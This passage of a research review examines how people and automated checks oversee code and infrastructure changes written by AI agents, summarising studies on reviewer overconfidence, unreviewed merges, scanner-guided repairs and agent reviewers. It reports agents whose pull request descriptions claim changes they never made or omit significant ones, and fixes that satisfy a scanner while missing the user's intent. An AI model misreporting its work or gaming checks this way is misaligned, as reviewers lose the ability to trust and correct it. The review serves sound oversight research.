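Overconfidence matters in review because a reviewer who feels sure of a file will merge it instead of asking a colleague to check it. The best-known evidence that AI assistance makes people overconfident comes from Perry and colleagues (2023), who gave 47 students and professionals five security-related programming tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was.

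Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI makes code less secure, according to a comparison in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C and found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues tested 25 people and found that GitHub Copilot improved security on harder problems but made no significant difference on easier ones.

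Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional Java developers. Each completed one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. The developers knew the researchers would judge the code's security as well as whether it worked.

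Copilot helped the developers write working code, especially on the harder Gmail task, but did not make their use of the security tools significantly safer. Only two developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. This later study tests the same concern as Perry and colleagues' study, but it is not a replication because the tasks and the assistant differ. It suggests that professional experience and advance warning are not enough to prevent overconfidence.

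The encrypted connection is a good stand-in for a configuration file because in both, a permissive setting can be dangerous without causing a visible problem. If a developer tells the program to trust any server's certificate, the connection will work, but it will also work for an attacker who impersonates the server. Someone who checks the code by running it won't notice this, just as someone who checks a firewall by connecting from the office won't notice that it is open to everyone.

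Participants in these experiments were writing code with an AI's help. Their task is closer to review without editing, in which the same developer often requests the change and approves it, than to review of a stranger's pull request. AI help also does not always raise confidence. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who were given an AI-written review were about as confident as those who worked alone.

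### What people learn when an agent writes the code

Bainbridge argued that people who stop doing a job by hand gradually lose the knowledge they need to supervise it. Two 2026 experiments test part of this argument by comparing people who let an AI write code with people who write it themselves.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students took an unannounced 12-question test on their own code.

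The agent's users built more accurate games in less time than the chatbot's users but understood them less well. When they had to pick which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their own files, the agent's users were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while the chatbot's users were right 96% of the time. On questions about what a piece of code was for, the agent's users scored 63% and the chatbot's users scored 86%.

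The agent's users and the chatbot's users scored almost the same, 74% and 75%, on the questions most like a reviewer's work, which asked how a given code change would affect the website. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves. If the second explanation is right, the loss of understanding matters less for review than the other scores suggest.

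The students then had to add features to their games without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that better starting code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. An engineer fixing an agent's Terraform during an outage would probably also benefit from tidy files but be hindered by not knowing them.

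Students' understanding also varied with how they reviewed the agent's changes. Those who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who sometimes let changes through by sending the next request. The groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file group had also done better on a web development test beforehand, so careful reading may not be the cause. Even that group scored below the average for students who had written their own code.

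Unlike the developers in the security experiments, these students judged their own ability fairly accurately. Those who rated their understanding lower tended to score lower. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. A team therefore can't assume engineers will go back to writing configuration by hand once they notice they no longer understand it.

The second experiment, by Anthropic, tested whether people learn a new skill while an AI helps them. The participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They all completed two short programming tasks, and half of the engineers had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which involve finding and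 explaining errors and so are the most similar to code review. Engineers with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

The scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, and Anthropic does not claim that the habits caused the scores. If the habits did, a developer who reviews an agent's Terraform could keep learning by asking why each setting is there.

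In both experiments, people worked for an hour or two on unfamiliar code. The results support Bainbridge's concern about newcomers, who may never acquire the knowledge that good reviewers rely on. They do not show that an engineer with ten years of Terraform experience would get worse after a year of only reviewing. Testing that would require following the same people for months. Such a decline might begin with the shift that Appelt and Glauben (2026) describe in *From Assistants to Agents*, where developers using Copilot's agent moved from working alongside the AI to passively supervising it. The 24 developers finished tasks in an unfamiliar project 61.7% faster with the agent than with Copilot's question-and-answer mode, and their code was not significantly more correct.

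### An operator who could not read the code

A healthcare practice is an extreme case of review without editing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She could not have written it herself, and checking it line by line was unrealistic. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and studied six months of project records.

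She kept control by deciding what the agents could access and which changes went live. The agents had no access to production data. She approved the approach before an agent wrote any code, and a separate agent reviewed the result. She then tested each change on a private copy of the platform before applying it to the real one. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing them each other's answers.

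This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but the clearest failures were in things she could not see. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report left missing checks out of its total, which inflated its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

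The backup problem resembles the missing line in the database example because the platform looks healthy until someone needs the backup. An experienced engineer might have tried restoring one early on, knowing that backups often fail this way. The operator learned similar lessons from incidents. She said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and began deliberately recreating faults to check that her tests failed.

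Ferris and Bonilla found that the operator's accumulated checks covered 69 of 84 items from published security guidance. That is a good result for someone without training, but it does not establish that the platform is secure. They did not compare her with a trained engineer, and she helped design the system of control they describe. The case shows that a person can stay in charge of the important decisions without reading the code, but it is much weaker evidence that such a person can judge whether the code is sound.

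### What the agent tells the reviewer

Reviewers often read an agent's description of a pull request before the diff, and some may read little else. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents with the changes themselves. They found a clear mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate, at 8.7%, followed by Cursor at 4.5%. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin were all below 1%, though the sample included only 220 pull requests from Claude Code.

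Gong and colleagues read 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed a change that it had not made. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or unfinished text. Omissions are probably the most dangerous of these for someone reviewing infrastructure, because a new permission that the description does not mention can stay in place for years, whereas people may notice a false claim when the promised feature is missing.

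Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests were probably abandoned drafts, not attempts to pass off unfinished work. Maintainers merged 3.4% of them, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Across all five agents, maintainers merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, so reviewers rejected most of the pull requests with bad descriptions, or at least left them unmerged.

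The 1.7% is a rough figure, and the true rate could easily be higher. It comes from a program that compares the length of the description with the size of the change, and checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions were edited and whether its wording suits the task. On pull requests that people had labelled by hand, the program found only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not mismatches.

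A description can also match the diff and still mislead. "Enables storage encryption for the customer database" accurately describes the line in the first example, so a reviewer who compared the description with the code would find no mismatch. The reviewer needs to know that the change destroys the database, and the agent can report this only if it has run the plan and read the result. An agent's claim that it has finished deserves similar caution, because agents in the Docker and repair benchmarks often stopped before the job was done.

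Agents could make review easier by pointing out what they are unsure of, but *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real developers' sessions with coding agents, found that they rarely do. Agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Users typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the work, but in a survey of 203 developers, 51% said that errors in plausible code were hard to spot.

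An agent that silently chooses how long to keep backups or who may connect hides the decision from the reviewer. Still, a low rate of questions is not always a fault, since most turns may not need one and an agent that asked about every setting would be exhausting to use. A developer can instead ask for a list of every setting the agent chose without instructions. Someone could then spot the guest Wi-Fi range and question it, but the missing backups would be listed only if the agent had considered them.

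## How much review takes place and what it costs

GitHub records every comment, approval and merge, so researchers can count how often an agent's change is merged without a visible response from a second person. These figures are easy to misread because researchers can't tell how often somebody read a file and said nothing. The figures also look worse for agents in some comparisons than in others.

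### Infrastructure changes that merged without comment

Soualhi and Suleiman, who want named owners to approve infrastructure changes, have made the most detailed count of such changes. They took 26,999 merged pull requests from two existing collections. AIDev supplied 21,855, all by agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 5,144, about half by agents and half by people. All were opened in June or July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

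A program sorted the files in each pull request by path and name. Soualhi and Suleiman focused on mixed changes, which touch both application code and infrastructure, such as a new feature together with the pipeline step that tests it. These made up about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests in both collections. Roughly three quarters of the mixed changes touched a pipeline, but at most a tenth touched a provisioning file such as Terraform.

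Mixed changes tend to be larger than others, and size alone could affect how people handle them. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired mixed changes with changes to application code only. Both changes in a pair came from the same agent, affected the same kind of component (such as a front end), used the same family of programming languages and had about the same number of application files. Either both included tests or neither did. This produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. About a third of the mixed changes had no close match, mostly because they were too large.

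The table shows how many changes were unreviewed merges, meaning changes merged with no comment or review from anyone but their author. Bot comments did not count as review.

| Author and collection | Mixed changes merged unreviewed | Application-only changes merged unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 56.2% | 42.5% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 19.0% | 21.5% |

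The agents' unreviewed mixed changes merged in a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. Mixed changes were slightly more likely than application-only ones to get a review in AIDev, but less likely in MOSAIC-3M. The MOSAIC-3M comparison had 80 pairs, so that difference could be due to chance.

Soualhi and Suleiman counted only merged pull requests, so they left out the changes that reviewers rejected, and review does the most good in those cases. They also did not match infrastructure-only changes, which were about as common as changes that mixed infrastructure with other files. A team that keeps its Terraform in a separate repository makes mostly infrastructure-only changes, so these percentages may not apply to it.

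### What a missing review means

A merge counted as unreviewed may still have been read carefully. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under the account of the developer who launched them, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. If a developer asks Codex for a change, studies the diff for an hour and merges it, GitHub shows a developer merging their own work without comment, which Soualhi and Suleiman's method counts as unreviewed. If the same developer uses Copilot and leaves one comment, the method counts an outside review.

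This matters a lot for AIDev, where Codex opened 77% of the agents' pull requests and accounted for 90% of their unreviewed merges. The figures show how often a second person left a trace on the pull request, not how often anyone read the change. The developer who requested the work may have been the only person who read it, though a colleague could still catch mistakes that take local knowledge to spot.

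The gap in human review between agents' and people's pull requests also looks smaller when the comparison is made within the same projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, including unmerged ones. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed another 23%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Many of these projects evidently record little human review, whoever wrote the code.

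About a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Duma and colleagues point out that maintainers may inspect a change without commenting, so the records cannot show how much oversight took place.

Some pull requests are merged too soon after they are opened for anyone to have read much in that time. Russo found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes with no review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's in the same projects. The developer may have read the change in the agent's window beforehand, but GitHub doesn't show whether they did.

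A small project may have nobody else to review a change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 391 Java projects, with a median of three people opening pull requests in each. Changes made with an agent's help merged in a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for people's changes. Counts of unreviewed merges treat a lone developer merging an agent's work on a hobby project the same as a bank doing so, although the bank takes a much larger risk.

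Recorded approvals can also overstate how much human review took place. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. Over two weeks in October 2026, 263 changes entered the main branch, not counting routine library updates by a bot, and every one had an approval from an account other than its author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which.

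One of the startup's two engineers said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer has agents read the code line by line and check the counts in infrastructure plans, then tests the agents' findings and decides whether to approve. The engineer therefore no longer checks directly for a line such as "1 to destroy", though the division of labour could be sensible. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

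More recent data suggest that people still review most changes in large AI projects, but comment less on each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined merged pull requests in open-source projects from 224 organisations up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many changes.

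Comments per thousand changed lines fell by much more. By June 2026, reviewers commented on AI-assisted changes at 36% of the early 2024 rate, and on other changes at 46%. Regular contributors had nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted, so the fall is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a sign of reduced attention but don't claim it proves that people understand less.

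### Changes from outside contributors

An unread change is most dangerous when it comes from a stranger, who may be an attacker targeting the project's pipelines. Soualhi and Suleiman separately analyzed 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from contributors who could not merge code. Outside reviewers looked at 82.7% of the changes written by people but only 63.6% of those written by agents. The gap remained after they adjusted for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the project's popularity. These figures cover every kind of change, so they do not show how often strangers' infrastructure files go unreviewed.

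It is also unclear whether all these agents were working for outsiders. Copilot and Devin opened just over half of the agents' pull requests in MOSAIC-3M. If Soualhi and Suleiman classified pull requests by the account that opened them, a bot launched by a project's owner could count as an outsider. Russo traced who had launched the agents in a set of AIDev projects and found that people with no formal link to the project accounted for only 3.7% of the agents' pull requests. The two studies use different samples and probably define outsiders differently, but Russo's low figure is a reason to doubt that maintainers accept a third of outsiders' AI-written changes without scrutiny.

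*On Autopilot?* (2026) gives the finding some support. It separates people working with AI from AI working alone, which reduces the problem with bot accounts. In its data, AI-assisted changes from people with little or no ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For changes written without AI, people with little or no ownership waited longer than core members. A project that accepts pull requests from strangers therefore has good reason to require approval for pipeline edits, even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

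### How long changes wait

In AIDev, changes that mixed infrastructure with application code took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for the application-only changes they were paired with. After adjusting for differences such as lines changed and the project's popularity, Soualhi and Suleiman estimated that including infrastructure multiplied the time to merge by 3.24. In the abstract, they describe this as the delay for reviewed changes, but they calculated it from all 687 pairs, reviewed or not.

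Mixed changes took a median of about 50 minutes longer than their partners, much less than the 13-hour gap between the medians, and some were faster. The long waits were concentrated among changes that people reviewed, which took a median of 49.8 hours.

The delay also varied with the kind of infrastructure file:

| Infrastructure files in the change | Pull requests | Time to merge, as a multiple | 95% confidence interval |
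|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | 532 | 3.83 | 2.92 to 5.02 |
| Provisioning, such as Terraform | 61 | 2.73 | 1.32 to 5.66 |
| Automation scripts | 109 | 1.52 | 0.83 to 2.79 |
| Containers | 108 | 1.13 | 0.66 to 1.96 |

Only the delays for pipelines and provisioning are statistically significant, and the provisioning estimate is very imprecise. A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean more scrutiny. Changes with pipelines waited longer than those with automation scripts but averaged fewer rounds of outside review (2.2 versus 3.1). Soualhi and Suleiman suggest that agents often cannot test a pipeline before submitting it, so a person has to deal with the failures afterwards. If so, some of the delay is repair time that an agent able to test its pipelines could avoid.

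MOSAIC-3M shows no delay. Its mixed changes took an estimated 0.79 times as long as their partners, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.67. Soualhi and Suleiman attribute this partly to the small sample, but the interval rules out a delay as large as the one in AIDev. They also note that many mixed changes in MOSAIC-3M merged unreviewed within half an hour. Another possible explanation is that the collections contain different mixes of agents, since AIDev lacked the file lists for nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests.

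The study's most serious weakness may be that the pairs did not have to come from the same project. Russo found that differences between projects account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, even after adjusting for the size of the change, the agent and the project's popularity. If slow-moving projects are more likely to keep infrastructure and application code together, their mixed changes will look slow for reasons unrelated to infrastructure.

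Figures from companies also reflect several causes at once. Larridin, a software vendor, quotes data from another vendor, LinearB, in which agents' pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 201 minutes for unassisted ones. The agents' changes may have been larger or less urgent. At Manji's startup, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after approval became compulsory, but the team also reorganised its tests and nearly tripled the number of changes it merged each week. Manji doesn't attribute the longer merge time to review alone.

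### What happened when one company doubled its output

The waiting times above do not measure reviewers' workload. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of 239 surveyed practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this extra load, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

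In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

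| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, or nine times as many. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

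The changes that did get human comments also took longer than before. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner, mainly because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same developer in the same month, though they did not go through more rounds of revision. All these times include waiting, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

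The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They also suggest that the comments reviewers stopped writing had not been catching many obvious faults, although the new AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead.

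This evidence is weaker for infrastructure, for which He and colleagues give no separate results. Developers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, but an open firewall or a missing backup can go unnoticed for months. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays steady. As developers used more AI, the number of reverting pull requests per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

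### How volume affects the number of errors that get through

A simple formula shows why the total matters:

escaped errors = number of changes × error rate × share of errors missed

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the tripling in volume, which is close to what He and colleagues measured. Suppose a team makes 100 infrastructure changes a month, one in ten contains a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Four of the ten errors then get through each month.

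| Situation | Changes | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Volume triples | 300 | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Volume triples and reviewers tire | 300 | 30 | 40% | 18 |
| Volume triples and reviewers improve | 300 | 30 | 87% | 4 |
| Volume triples and agents improve | 300 | 10 | 60% | 4 |

With three times as many changes to read, reviewers must cut the share of errors they miss from 40% to about 13%, and so catch about 87%, to let through no more than before. The 87% does not depend on the assumption that one change in ten is wrong, provided the error rate is the same before and after the increase. The rate could rise because agents' longer changes leave more room for mistakes in each one, or fall because better models should make fewer mistakes per line.

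A team that delivers three times as many useful features might reasonably accept 12 errors instead of four if the errors are small and easy to fix. Accepting more errors makes less sense if one could delete or expose a customer database, because a single case can cost more than the extra features are worth.

The illustration also assumes that someone reviews every change. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review fell from 89% to 68% of changes as the volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. If human reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the changes they reviewed and all the errors in the other changes got through, the number of missed errors would have risen almost fourfold, from 4.7 to 18.4 for every 100 changes made before the increase. This estimate leaves out the AI reviewers, which probably caught some of these errors.

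Automated checks could remove two thirds of the errors before review, which would bring the number reaching reviewers back down to ten. Reviewers might then catch fewer than 60% of those ten, because the errors that tools miss, such as giving the wrong network access, are often hard for people to spot too.

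## What automated checks catch and miss

A configuration change can go through five kinds of automated check before it takes full effect: a parser and schema check, a plan, a policy scanner, a trial deployment and a staged rollout. These checks are good at finding files that fail to parse, plan or deploy, but much worse at finding files that deploy something other than what the person asked for. They find insecure settings only where someone has written a rule or test for them.

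### From the parser to the staged rollout

Terraform's first check is the command `terraform validate`, which tests whether the files are valid and internally consistent, including setting names and value types (HashiCorp, *terraform validate command*). It therefore catches a missing bracket and most made-up settings. It ignores variable values, Terraform's state and the cloud provider, so AWS may still reject the request. Dockerfiles and pipelines have similar checkers, such as hadolint and actionlint.

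For Kubernetes, the equivalent is a set of official schemas that specify which fields each type of object requires and allows. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, measured how much these schemas help when a model repairs faulty manifests. GPT-5.4 corrected 90.6% of the faults when given a description of each, but introduced 392 new ones. The researchers then added Kubecurity, a program that checks each file against the schemas before and after the model edits it. The correction rate rose to 98.6%, and the number of new faults fell to 79.

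Kubecurity also changes the files, which carries its own risk. It fills in missing required fields with default values and deletes invalid sections, and a deleted section might contain a setting the author wanted but misplaced. Ghorab and colleagues counted a file as corrected if it passed schema validation and three scanners no longer reported problems, but they warn that such a file may still work incorrectly when it runs.

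The plan also checks Terraform's state and the real resources, so it can catch a missing variable value or a reference to a network that no longer exists. But Qiu, Kon and colleagues point out in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* that correct Terraform can still break the cloud's requirements and fail only at deployment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a file that names an outdated machine image. The plan also succeeds when the number of servers is wrong, so a person or a policy check has to catch the error.

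A policy scanner checks a file for the insecure settings covered by its rules, but it doesn't test whether the file will deploy. It can catch a departure from the request only if the team has written the requirement as a rule, such as "all servers must be in Ireland". Scanners also give different results from each other and miss many faults, and a warning has no effect unless it blocks the merge or someone acts on it. When Ghorab and colleagues scanned 73 Kubernetes projects, they found 336 misconfigurations in the early versions, and only 72 of these were gone by the stable release. The projects fixed 55% of the problems with resources and health checks but only 16% of those with access and privileges. The study doesn't show whether the maintainers had seen any warnings, so they may not have known about the faults.

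A trial deployment creates the resources somewhere harmless. The system in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) first uses LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on an ordinary computer, for quick results, then deploys to a temporary cloud account for final confirmation. A real account will reject the outdated machine image, but an imitation might accept it. The team can also run tests in the real account, such as checking that a connection from outside the office fails. The same system estimates costs, which could expose a server ten times larger than anyone intended.

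A temporary account starts out empty, with no old database to replace, so the encryption line that would destroy the customer database deploys there without errors. To find that problem, the team would have to deploy the previous version, add some records, and then apply the change.

In a staged rollout, the team applies a change to a small part of the running system and continues only if nothing goes wrong. By default, Kubernetes does a basic version of this by replacing containers a few at a time and stopping if the new ones don't become ready. It can detect whether the program inside a container works only if the manifest includes a health check, which an agent may have left out. Staging limits the harm only from visible faults, so it doesn't catch a firewall left open. Some changes can't be made in stages, such as replacing a company's only customer database.

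| Check | Does not parse | Plan fails | Deployment fails | Not what the person asked for | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser and schema | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Plan | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Only if someone reads it or a policy covers it | Only if someone reads it or a policy covers it |
| Policy scanner | Usually | No | No | Only if a rule covers it | If a rule covers it |
| Trial deployment | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only if a test covers it | Only if a test covers it |
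| Staged rollout | Yes | Yes | Yes, after it starts | If it causes visible trouble | Rarely |

### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

An agent can use a scanner's warnings to correct its own files. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested how well this works on 70 misconfigured files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. The files came from the test suite of the scanner Checkov, and each one broke a different rule that the model had to fix. A repair had to pass three gates:

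1. Checkov can parse the repaired file.
2. The original warning has gone.
3. No new warnings have appeared.

Chauhan gave the files to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Each model tried to repair every file under three setups, for 630 runs in total. The first setup was a plain request to fix the security problem. The second was a detailed request that also gave the rule, the affected resource and the line numbers, and required an answer in a fixed format. The third used the detailed request and allowed up to two retries, each with the failed attempt, the gate results and Checkov's output.

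All but one of the 630 repairs parsed, and the exception was a Kubernetes file from Maverick. Far fewer of the Terraform repairs passed all three gates:

| Model | Plain request | Detailed request | Detailed request with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

In one failed repair, the file defined servers with unencrypted disks. Sonnet changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false, which removed the servers' public addresses but left the disks unencrypted. A reviewer who skimmed the diff would see a sensible security improvement. The second gate caught the mistake because the encryption warning remained, and Sonnet added the encryption on its next attempt.

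Surprisingly, the detailed request did worse than the plain one. Chauhan says that naming one resource led the models to ignore others in the same file with the same fault. The second gate checks the whole file, so a model could repair the named resource and still fail. The first-attempt scores therefore probably make the models look worse than they were. Two files were impossible to pass for a similar reason, and without them Opus's final score would be 46 out of 48.

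Most of the benefit came from the first retry. Opus repaired 17 files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third. Feedback occasionally made results worse. Sonnet failed with feedback on three files that it had repaired after a plain request, but it repaired 15 others that it had not. After feedback, the models fixed 97% of the missing encryption but only 47% of the insecure defaults. Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method, while Maverick repaired 45% after a plain request and 100% with feedback.

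Chauhan concludes that verification matters more than the model's capability, because Maverick with feedback beat Opus without it at about a twelfth of the cost per successful repair. That comparison is fair for a team on a tight budget. But Opus with feedback cost less than five cents per repair and fixed 92% of the Terraform files, compared with 70% for Maverick, so a team that cares about security has good reason to pay for both the stronger model and the feedback.

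The main limit of the experiment is that Checkov supplied the files, guided the repairs and judged the results. A pass shows that the file complies with Checkov's rules, but is little evidence that it does what its owner wanted. If the servers in the example were meant to be public, Sonnet's first repair would have taken a website offline, and none of the gates would have caught the problem. The one-line fix that destroys the customer database would probably pass all three gates, because it removes a warning and adds none. A model could also pass by deleting the faulty resource. Chauhan measured the size of each repair, which might expose a deletion, but did not use that measure as a gate.

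Results from another scanner, Trivy, have the same limit. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, the share of files from WizardCoder, an older open model, that passed Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42.1% after the model was given the scanners' output. But Trivy supplied part of that output as well as the score. A fairer test would use one scanner to guide the repairs and another to score them, and have an engineer compare the result with the original request.

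### Agents as reviewers

An agent that reviews changes can comment on problems that no rule covers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers respond to such comments, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested.

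Adoption is a rough measure of a suggestion's quality, because a developer may ignore a correct suggestion or fix the problem another way. Zhong and colleagues read 383 of the agents' unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were wrong, often because they would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer had chosen a different fix.

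The agents also made far more suggestions than people did, about 88,000 compared with 26,000. By my arithmetic, developers adopted roughly 14,600 suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people, which left about 73,000 other agent suggestions to deal with. Reviewers who see that many false or trivial alarms may start to skip warnings, including the one about the firewall.

When people reviewed AI-written code instead, the conversations had 11.8% more rounds than reviews of human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds. Some of the extra rounds were wasted. In one project, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one.

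Over 95% of agents' review comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement, while 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. A question like "who needs to connect to this?" is one of the few ways to discover that a valid address range belongs to the wrong network. An agent could ask it too, but only someone who knows the network can answer.

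Zhong and colleagues give no separate results for configuration files, but *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) compares a language model with scanners on Kubernetes files. The model flagged 3,209 misconfigurations, while the scanners Snyk and Kube Score flagged 1,058 and 1,082. The paper attributes the difference to complex faults that fixed rules overlook. That is plausible, but the model may also have raised more false warnings. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to wrongly judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

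### Whether models miss the same mistakes

If a model omits a backup setting because of a blind spot, it may also miss the omission when it reviews the file. Monperrus accepts that a model's blind spots as an author and as a reviewer may be related, and would leave security approval to specialised models. To catch missed defects more generally, he would run several independent agents, perhaps based on different models and instructions, and merge a change only when they all agree. This could also catch defects that a model misses as both author and reviewer, but only if the agents tend to miss different things.

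Models recognise many of their own mistakes when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this on 89 pieces of model-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable. When asked to check their own code for security problems, the models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%), while CodeQL, a scanner for program code, had flagged none. An agent that writes a file without considering security may therefore still spot the flaw in a separate review. However, every piece of code in this test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

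Results also vary a great deal between models. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examines models that translated programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then checked whether the programs still behaved the same. Overall, the models caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour they had introduced, but one model missed all of its own. In one review, that model correctly explained that the division sign works differently in Python 2 and Python 3, but then concluded that the program's behaviour was unchanged because the original and the translation used the same sign.

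Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for ten models that judged other models' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and together the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

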